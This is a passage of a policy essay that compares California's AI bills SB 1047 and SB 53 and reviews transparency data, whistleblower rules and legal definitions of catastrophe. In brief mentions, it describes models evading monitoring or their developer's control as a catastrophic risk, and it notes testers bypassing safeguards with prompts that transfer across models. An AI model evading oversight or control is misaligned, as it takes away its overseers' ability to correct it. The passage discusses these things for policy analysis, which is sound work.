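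The fifth area was who uses a model after its release, and for what. A developer that lets anyone download its weights may not know, so the group suggested collecting figures from the companies that host models, which can count downloads and users.

The 2025 policy report preferred public disclosure to disclosure to the government alone, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice when a technology does harm. Some details, such as an unrepaired security flaw, would go first to the people who could fix them.

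The working group used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how little companies disclosed. (Foundation models are general-purpose models, including frontier models, that other companies can build products on.) Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score developers on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. They wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), when the project began, that they wanted to track whether the industry was becoming more or less open. In the 2024 edition, fourteen developers earned on average 32 percent of the points for disclosing the sources of their data, 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for their models' effects on society. Bommasani helps lead the index, so the working group was partly relying on its own members' measurements, though companies can contest their scores before publication.

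The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025, six months after the California Report. It reported that the average total had fallen from 58 to about 41. The average for risks fell to 32 percent, while safeguards rose to 37 percent and effects on society to 29 percent. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers had made the test stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, and scored a somewhat different set of companies.

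There are better signs that companies had become less open. According to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that a stricter test cannot explain.

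The 2025 results also help explain why the working group did not want to leave disclosure to the market. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues suggested that companies publish capability scores because good ones attract customers, but are reluctant to publish risks because doing so might lead to lawsuits.

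Bommasani and colleagues hoped that disclosure could change these incentives. If customers and the public could compare companies' safety practices, and outsiders had verified them, companies might compete to be safer in a "race to the top". A company could also reduce its legal exposure by showing that it had followed good practice. The index offers only weak support for this. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have their own reasons to want this information, and it said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues inferred that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a high one. However, the index is voluntary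 and its researchers mostly cannot check what companies tell them, so it does not show how companies would respond to a legal duty to disclose, backed by verification.

### Outside testers and employees

A developer can disclose only what it knows, and the working group doubted that developers alone could understand the risks of such a new technology. It called independent testing essential. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in AI models, far more than any company employs for that work. They have more varied backgrounds than a company's own testers and don't depend on the developer for their pay.

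Outside testers often need the company's permission. To learn whether a model would help with a crime, a tester usually has to try to get around its safeguards, which many companies' terms of service prohibit. A tester who finds a flaw could lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues supported the idea and compared it to the protections for people who look for security holes in ordinary software.

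Testers would also need somewhere to send their findings. A prompt that defeats the safeguards of one company's model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed. Publishing the findings immediately could help criminals, so the group wanted a system for notifying all the affected companies first.

A safe harbor mostly helps people who test models that are already public. This works well for many kinds of harm, since a developer can fix a flaw and update its chatbot. It works less well for a model with published weights, which the developer cannot recall if a tester discovers a month later that the model helps people make weapons. An independent evaluator would have to test such a model before release, with the company's cooperation. The group wanted more openness about such tests and suggested that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI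 institutes, but it did not propose a mandatory annual audit like the one in SB 1047. Several commenters had told the group that there were too few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for their work.

Employees can see things that outside testers cannot, such as an alarming result that a company decided not to publish. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies joined researchers in an open letter that called for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Bommasani and colleagues set out the main choices for a whistleblower law without drafting one. Lawmakers have to decide whether to protect contractors as well as employees. Doing so would expose more misconduct but require companies to set up more reporting channels. Lawmakers also have to decide where workers should take complaints, such as to the company's board or a government office, and whether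 workers can remain anonymous.

The most important choice in a whistleblower law is which reports to protect. Many existing laws protect people who report violations of the law. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips a test to meet a deadline. It may not have broken any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. The group suggested that lawmakers consider also covering good-faith reports of risk. It deliberately did not address how the state would enforce the protections or how they would interact with non-disclosure agreements, although it called both matters essential. This is a significant gap, because an employee who fears being sued over a non-disclosure agreement may stay silent even if the law protects whistleblowers.

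### Incident reports

The group called incident reporting "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. Drug trials cannot reveal every side effect, so doctors and patients report problems after a drug goes on sale. According to Bommasani and colleagues, anyone designing a similar system for AI has to decide which events to report, what to include, who has to report, and who receives the reports.

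In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can admit mistakes without confessing directly to the agency that regulates them. For AI, the group recommended requiring developers to report and allowing users to do so voluntarily. Reports would go to agencies with relevant expertise, which could share anonymized lessons with other developers.

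The 2025 report advised the state to begin by collecting reports on a small, precisely defined set of harms. Other reporting systems have sometimes collected so many trivial reports that officials struggled to find the important ones. California could add to the list as it learned more, just as it has expanded its data breach law several times.

This advice is sensible for common harms but harder to apply to catastrophes. If the law defines an event by the damage done, the first report about an AI-assisted pandemic will arrive after the pandemic has begun. The list would have to include warning signs, such as the theft of a model's weights or a failed attack. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned that systems in other fields collect reports of near misses, but did not say which near misses an AI developer should report.

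The group acknowledged two other problems. Many people fail to report events even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Someone also has to read the reports, which can be expensive. The federal cybersecurity agency expected its own mandatory reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the group thought the benefits would probably be far greater.

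One of the group's suggestions seems to undermine the others. It would let a developer skip mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would reward testing, but the state needs incident reports because tests miss things. If the most careful developers stopped reporting, the state would lose its best chance to learn which tests had predicted real problems.

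### Which developers to cover

Duties like these need a threshold so that a student does not have to file the same paperwork as Google. Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Comparable rule in another field | When a developer knows the figure | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its number of employees | Employers with 10 or fewer workers can skip some injury records | At any time | Generally undesirable |
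| The cost of building the model, such as training compute | Factories need a permit if they emit more than a set tonnage of pollution | Before training | At most a first filter |
| The model's abilities, such as its score on a hacking test | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training | Promising, but unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's effects, such as its number of users | The EU scrutinizes online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

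A threshold based on company size could miss a small firm with a powerful model and include a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. Training compute is more practical because there are established ways to measure it, and the owner of a data center may be able to check a developer's figure. But it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, and newer models gain some of their ability by using more computing power while answering a question. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Training compute has also never been a measure of how many people would use a model, or for what.

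This partly supports Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 relied too heavily on size. However, the group still saw a use for compute. The legislature cannot use test results to decide who has to run the tests, so it needs to start with a measure that is easy to obtain. Compute could identify the developers that must test and disclose, and their results could then show which models deserve closer attention. The group cited the EU's AI Act as an example of a flexible approach. The Act treats models trained with 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk by default, but it also lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and lets a panel of scientists raise an alert about a model below that threshold. Bommasani and colleagues wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold, whereas the annual updates in SB 1047 would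 only have allowed them to adjust the threshold.

### Why a duty to inform needs less proof

A duty to inform largely avoids Lofgren's objection about weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strict safety rule would cost $1 billion and reliably prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2 percent. One legislator thinks the chance is 10 percent, another thinks it is 0.1 percent, and neither has the data to persuade the other. Both could still vote for a $10 million disclosure law if they expected it to reveal which of them was closer to the truth. Depending on what was disclosed, the state might then prevent a disaster or avoid an unnecessary rule.

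The argument depends on companies being able to disclose more with little effort or harm. Bommasani and colleagues said that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also thought that companies could reveal much more with almost no harm to security, privacy or trade secrets. The 2025 index offers some evidence for this. Eight of the thirteen companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

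The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to accept a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not too burdensome. The amount of compute used in training easily fits that description, but the state most needs information that doesn't, such as a company's opinion on whether its model could help a terrorist.

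The state still needs some reason to suspect a problem before it imposes a duty to inform, or it could demand reports on anything. The developers' own warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks seem to be reason enough, even if they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

### What finding would change the rules?

Information is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the state does. In the example above, the disclosure law wastes $10 million if both legislators would vote the same way whatever it revealed. The working group's advice is weakest on this point. It wrote that seeing developers' safety practices would help clarify whether more intervention was necessary to bring risk down to "acceptable levels", but it didn't define an acceptable level or name any test result that should trigger a stricter duty or end an existing one.

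Some developers' own policies are more specific, such as Anthropic's test for when a model needs its ASL-3 safeguards. A state could similarly require an independent audit before release if a controlled trial showed that novices with the model got much further toward producing a pathogen than novices with a search engine. It could let the testing requirement expire if several generations of models gave no such advantage. Bommasani and colleagues suggested no thresholds for the state, but they did suggest that companies' thresholds could help the industry agree on which risks to measure, preferably with outside auditors to keep the standards consistent.

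Without such a rule, it's easier to imagine evidence that would make the law stricter than evidence that would relax it. One well-designed trial with a worrying result could justify a new duty. A year without incident reports might mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it, and a reassuring test covers only the model tested, not its more capable successor. People who consider catastrophic risk speculative therefore have some reason to fear that a temporary search for evidence would become permanent. People who fear a catastrophe worry instead that industry could respond to every alarming result by asking for more research, as the tobacco companies did.

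The group did not put any one body in charge of the decision. Agencies that received incident reports could act under their existing powers, but any new power would have to come from the legislature, which could let them expand the list of reportable events. Some commenters doubted that California's government had the technical expertise for this. Developers would also keep a lot of influence, since they would design many of the tests and be the first to interpret them.

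The charge of "transparency washing" is therefore serious. Critics use the term for disclosure that replaces real change, where companies publish documents and officials file them but nobody becomes safer. Bommasani and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that transparency is a means to accountability, is "often insufficient" without ways to verify what companies say, and neither repairs a harm nor prevents the next one. But they thought public disclosure under clear standards would let journalists, researchers and officials jointly pressure companies. They added that "a concrete plan of action" for using the information would help ensure real progress.

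The history of the index gives limited support to the first part of this reply. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, though a company can easily stop volunteering it, as AI21 Labs later did. The index also illustrates the critics' point, because in 2025 the researchers generally gave a company credit for explaining that a contract prevented it from answering a question. That is reasonable in a measure of openness, but it provides no information about safety.

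The second part of the reply is more convincing, but the California Report did not supply the plan. It endorsed no bill and did not recommend imposing liability for catastrophes or requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. It did not argue against those measures either, and it described gathering evidence as a complement to other policies, such as incentives for developers to buy insurance. A legislator could cite the report in support of a law that only required disclosure or one that also imposed liability.

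## What did SB 53 keep from SB 1047, and what did it drop?

Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plan for public computing. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the new state board and the duties on cloud providers.

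SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety plan and their assessments of catastrophic risk.

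| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm; no release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | None; a large developer must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" | No duty |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol that satisfies the duty of care | Frontier AI framework that covers ten topics |
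| At release | Detailed test records; signed statement to the attorney general within 30 days | Public transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| State body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None; the Department of Technology advises on definitions |
| Computing providers | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut down their computing | No duty |
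| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Other remedies | Injunctions, damages and punitive damages | None listed, except for whistleblowers |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and officers | Employees, with the broadest protection for some safety staff |
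| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute, if the state funds it | The same, due a year later |

### The safety plan and the release report

SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to contain protections that "would successfully comply with the developer's duty to take reasonable care" and to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. A developer would have broken the law as soon as it adopted a poor protocol.

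SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The developer has to explain which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them and what safeguards it then applies. It also has to cover its use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased model weights, response to incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades monitoring. The remaining topics are mostly about governance, such as how the company incorporates industry standards and who makes sure staff follow the framework.

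The law sets no minimum for any of these. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 11 analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". For example, a developer has to discuss outside evaluators, but it could apparently write that it doesn't use any.

Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers.

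SB 53 requires developers to tell the public more about each model than SB 1047 would have. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in the system card it probably publishes already.

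SB 1047 required far more detailed test records, but most would have stayed in the company's files. The public would have received redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, with no guarantee of seeing a particular model's test results. A short public summary of every model may serve the working group's goal of gathering evidence better than detailed records that few people can read.

SB 53 adds two other duties. Large developers must send OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

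### What SB 53 leaves out

A full shutdown under SB 1047 would have included any training still under way. The developer would have had to consider whether shutting down might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the model. SB 53 requires a company's framework to address how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and the company may choose to include a shutdown plan.

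SB 53 dropped all of SB 1047's rules for computing providers. According to California Legislature records, SB 1047 would have required a company that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The company would also have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. The attorney general could have used these records to find a developer that had trained a covered model without telling anyone. Under SB 53, the state mostly depends on developers to recognize that the law applies to them.

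SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Board of Frontier Models. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. SB 53 kept CalCompute almost unchanged, including the condition that nothing happens until the state funds it.

### What each law would penalize

To penalize a developer for carelessness under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the developer had taken too little care over a serious risk. Lofgren had argued that the science was too immature for anyone to judge such matters reliably.

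SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. In most of these cases the attorney general only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote. A judge who doubts that catastrophic AI risk is real could still find that a company had not run a test it promised.

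This is probably SB 53's best answer to the objection that catastrophic risk is speculative, because the state can enforce most of the law without proving that a catastrophe is likely. The drawback is that nobody has to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing to train. However, SB 53's penalties, unlike SB 1047's, do not depend on harm or an imminent threat.

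SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 specifies no civil penalty for doing so.

### A weak plan, faithfully followed

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its framework requires only a multiple-choice exam, and it allows the release of any model that scores below 95 percent. Other leading developers run trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. The company's model scores 90 percent, and the company publishes the score and releases the model, as its framework allows.

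The company would probably owe nothing under SB 53. The attorney general could argue that such a thin plan doesn't count as a framework, because the law defines one as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the company does have a protocol, and the law sets no standard for how good it has to be. The attorney general could also argue that the company misled the public by presenting the exam as an adequate test, but that would be hard to prove if the company sincerely and reasonably believed the exam was adequate.

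SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The company in this example does well on faithfulness and badly on the other three. Before anyone was hurt, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to withdraw the model. If someone had then used the model in an attack, the company could have faced a $20 million penalty as well as damages. It might still have won, for instance by showing that its exam had predicted laboratory results well.

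Suppose a second company promises to run the trials with novices but skips one to meet a deadline, and nothing goes wrong. SB 53 allows an immediate penalty of up to $1 million. The company would also have broken SB 1047, which required a developer to implement its protocol "as written", and a court could have ordered it to run the trial. But it would have owed no civil penalty unless skipping the trial had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

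SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, because it is harsher on a company that made a better promise. The law's main safeguard is that developers must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Customers, journalists and legislators can then see that a company has weakened its plan, but the law doesn't let the attorney general block the change.

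### What negligence law still covers

SB 53 dropped the statutory duty of care, but someone injured by a model developer's carelessness can still sue for negligence. SB 53's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 1047 contained the same words. The injured person has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the injury.

SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue a developer, even before anyone was injured, and would have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers. Without those provisions, a court would have to work out from general principles whether a developer owes a duty to strangers who are hurt by a user's crime. A private lawsuit for damages also normally has to wait until there is a victim, which would be too late to prevent a harm such as a pandemic.

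SB 53 might still make some negligence cases easier to win. A plaintiff could use other companies' published frameworks to show what a careful developer does. In California, a court can presume negligence if a defendant's violation of a safety law caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. People harmed by a developer that ignored its own framework could try to invoke that rule. A company that followed a weak framework would not have broken SB 53, but following the law would not by itself be a defense.

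### From January to September 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two of the less contested parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July, three weeks after the California Report came out, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the report's "trust, but verify" approach and called the bill "a work in progress".

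The next changes made the bill stricter. In its July 16 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a capability dangerous, tell the attorney general when a model first crossed some of them, and explain why they decided to release a model. They would also have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the bill would not require them to have that ability.

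The largest addition was a yearly audit by an independent firm. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that there were few qualified AI auditors and delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support any conclusion. They might not have objected to a weak protocol if it was clear and the developer had followed it faithfully.

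Amendments had removed most of these provisions by September 5. They cut the audits, the disclosure about shutdown, and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The July version had required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but under the amended bill they would send OES confidential summaries. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and calls the new enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047.

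Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their plans, and the September text also required them to "comply with" those plans. The final version also applies some basic duties to developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments would have exempted.

The legislature also softened its formal findings. The July version stated that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies developed it carefully, while the final version states that "there is concern" about this. The edit has little practical effect because findings impose no duties. But the working group had just published a report arguing that the evidence was growing. The legislature acted on the group's conclusion and cited the report for recent advances in capabilities, but described the evidence of risk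 more cautiously than the group had.

It is unclear who asked for which amendment. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The legislature returned to auditing in 2026, and Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

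### How much of "verify" became law

SB 53 follows much of the working group's advice on disclosure. Of the five areas where the group thought companies revealed too little, the law directly addresses the security of model weights, risks and safeguards, and the results of pre-release tests. Another California law already required developers of generative AI to document their training data. The main omission is information about who uses a model and for what, since a developer only has to state the uses it intended. As the group recommended, the law requires developers to report incidents and lets members of the public report them voluntarily.

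SB 53 adopted much less of the group's advice on independent testing. The July bill had followed that advice by requiring developers to disclose how much access an outside evaluator had, how independent the evaluator was and any limits on what it could reveal. Under the final law, developers must disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could report that an outside firm had tested its model without disclosing that the firm had only three days to do so. SB 53 also contains no safe harbor for researchers who test models without permission.

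Dropping the audits departed less clearly from the report. The committee thought audits matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but the group had not proposed making them mandatory. A legislator could honestly say that SB 53 followed the report's specific recommendations, even though it provided little practical support for verification.

SB 53 first uses training compute to decide which developers to cover, as the working group suggested. It then uses revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties, although the group considered thresholds based on company size generally undesirable. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. The group used much the same criteria to compare thresholds.

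Outsiders have trouble checking which developers SB 53 covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and classed only OpenAI as large. The true number may well be higher, because companies often keep their training compute secret and SB 53 does not require them to publish it.

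The state can penalize a company for lying only after someone discovers the lie. Without audits, cloud records or guaranteed access for researchers, that person will often be an employee.

### Whistleblower protection

California already had a general whistleblower law. It protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and it does not cover contractors.

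SB 53 made this older law much more useful at AI companies by giving employees more violations to report. A large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework now violates state law as well as its own policy, so any employee who learns of it can report it, including an accountant or a receptionist. LawAI makes the same point about misleading safety claims and unreported incidents.

The law also creates a new protection for "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk that a critical safety incident will happen. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with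 the power to investigate. The danger can come from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably do, and notes that a broad reading might include anyone responsible for information security. A narrow reading might cover only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An employee would have to guess which reading a court would adopt before deciding whether to speak up.

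Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those who are accused. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice or in writing once a year.

If a company punishes a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can temporarily block the punishment, and its order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees. According to LawAI, the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company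 this size, so the threat of a lawsuit matters much more. SB 1047 relied on the same fine.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. This partly fills a gap in the California Report, which did not address non-disclosure agreements. The ban doesn't give anyone a right to speak to journalists.

### Is the protection an illusion?

The July version of the bill protected every employee and gave some protection to outside firms that assessed catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press found that between September 2 and 5, legislators replaced dozens of lines and left contractors, freelancers, board members and most staff out of the protections. In December it published an article arguing that the law had created only the illusion of protection, and reporting that employees were protected only if a safety problem had already hurt someone or they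 correctly predicted a catastrophe.

The statute does not support that reading. The outlet seems to have treated the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers events that have already caused harm, as a list of what employees may report. In the whistleblower chapter, that definition helps determine which employees are covered. A covered employee who has good reason to think that a model could help terrorists make a nerve agent can report it before anyone uses the model. Any employee of a large developer can report a skipped test immediately. The outlet also wrote that the working group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, but the group had only set out the arguments for and against.

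Other parts of the criticism are sound. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws. Neither law protects a contractor who finds something alarming, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee. An employee outside the safety staff who notices a danger, but no violation, isn't protected either.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk also makes it hard for employees to know whether they would be protected if they reported a danger. An engineer may be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing how many people it could hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". This exaggerates a little, since the employee needs only reasonable cause. But LawAI has a similar concern, noting that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify,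 while whistleblower laws in states such as New York can cover a serious danger to a single person.

Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that if the company works out who sent a sincere but poorly supported report, that employee may have no claim under the law.

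When the Public Press asked Wiener in November whether the law protected people who spoke up before any harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after." He was right. He also called the law "a very bold new step" because it protected reports about practices that might be legal. That protection is new for California's AI companies, but state law already protected health care workers who reported unsafe conditions that broke no law, and federal law gives similar protection to aviation and railroad workers.

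Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing more fully. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, some would use it unfairly, and companies might lose trade secrets or face public attacks. This is a reasonable concern about disclosures to the press, but a weaker argument for excluding contractors, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and it exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests.

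In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the law with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights, but found that it fell short. That seems about right. An employee who catches a large developer breaking its own promises has real protection, which the working group had found that existing laws often lack. An employee who thinks the promises themselves are inadequate has much less protection, and a contractor who thinks so has almost none. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

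## How does SB 53 define a catastrophe, and what must be reported?

Most of SB 53's duties depend on two terms. Large developers must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and all frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". The legislature defined both in more detail than SB 1047 defined "critical harm", and which events developers must report to the state depends on a few words in each definition.

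### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

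- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough.

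The single-incident condition makes it hard to count harm that builds up gradually. If a model ran an online scam without supervision and took $600 from each of two million people, the losses would total $1.2 billion. The law's list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, but a court might treat the scam as two million small incidents instead of one large one. The July 2025 version of the bill would have covered the scam more clearly, because it applied to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

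The list also omits ordinary mistakes. Suppose hospitals rely on a model to calculate doses, and an error kills 80 patients. The deaths would fall outside the list because nobody built a weapon, the error is not murder or assault, and the model didn't evade anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered this case, since its definition included crimes of gross negligence and a general category of "other grave harms".

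SB 53 explicitly excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, such as a lawful military cyber operation. It also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Another exclusion covers information that the public could get "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. This is the statute's version of marginal risk, and it is a little stricter than the one in SB 1047, the 2024 bill, which would have let a developer point out that a smaller chatbot, below the compute threshold, gave the public the same answer.

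SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable" and "material", but it defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. "Foreseeable" in negligence law roughly means that a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, and a "material" risk is one large enough to matter. People who consider the danger speculative could say that a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic is not material, while people who focus on the number of possible deaths could say that it is. The objection that catastrophic risk is speculative therefore remains, as a dispute about what these two words mean.

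A large developer can't use that dispute to avoid the subject, because its framework must describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". But the developer can reach a reassuring conclusion, and the law provides no probability to check that conclusion against.

### Critical harm and the move from 100 people to 50

SB 1047 used a lower dollar figure, $500 million, and no casualty figure. It would have adjusted the dollar figure annually for inflation, while SB 53's $1 billion is fixed. At 3 percent inflation, SB 1047's figure would have taken about 23 years to reach $1 billion.

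Besides their numbers, the definitions in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in which attacks they cover. SB 1047's cyberattack provision was limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, but it included a "series of cyberattacks" and cases where the model gave a human attacker "precise instructions". SB 53 covers a cyberattack on any target, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which people use the model as an expert adviser and make every decision themselves is therefore outside the provision, however much damage it does. For weapons, SB 53 includes attacks that destroy property without hurting many people, which SB 1047 could have covered only through its general category.

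In July 2025, SB 53's casualty threshold was 100 people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that month that such a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". New York's legislature had approved a similar bill in June with the same thresholds, 100 people or $1 billion, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). By September 5, SB 53's casualty threshold had dropped to 50.

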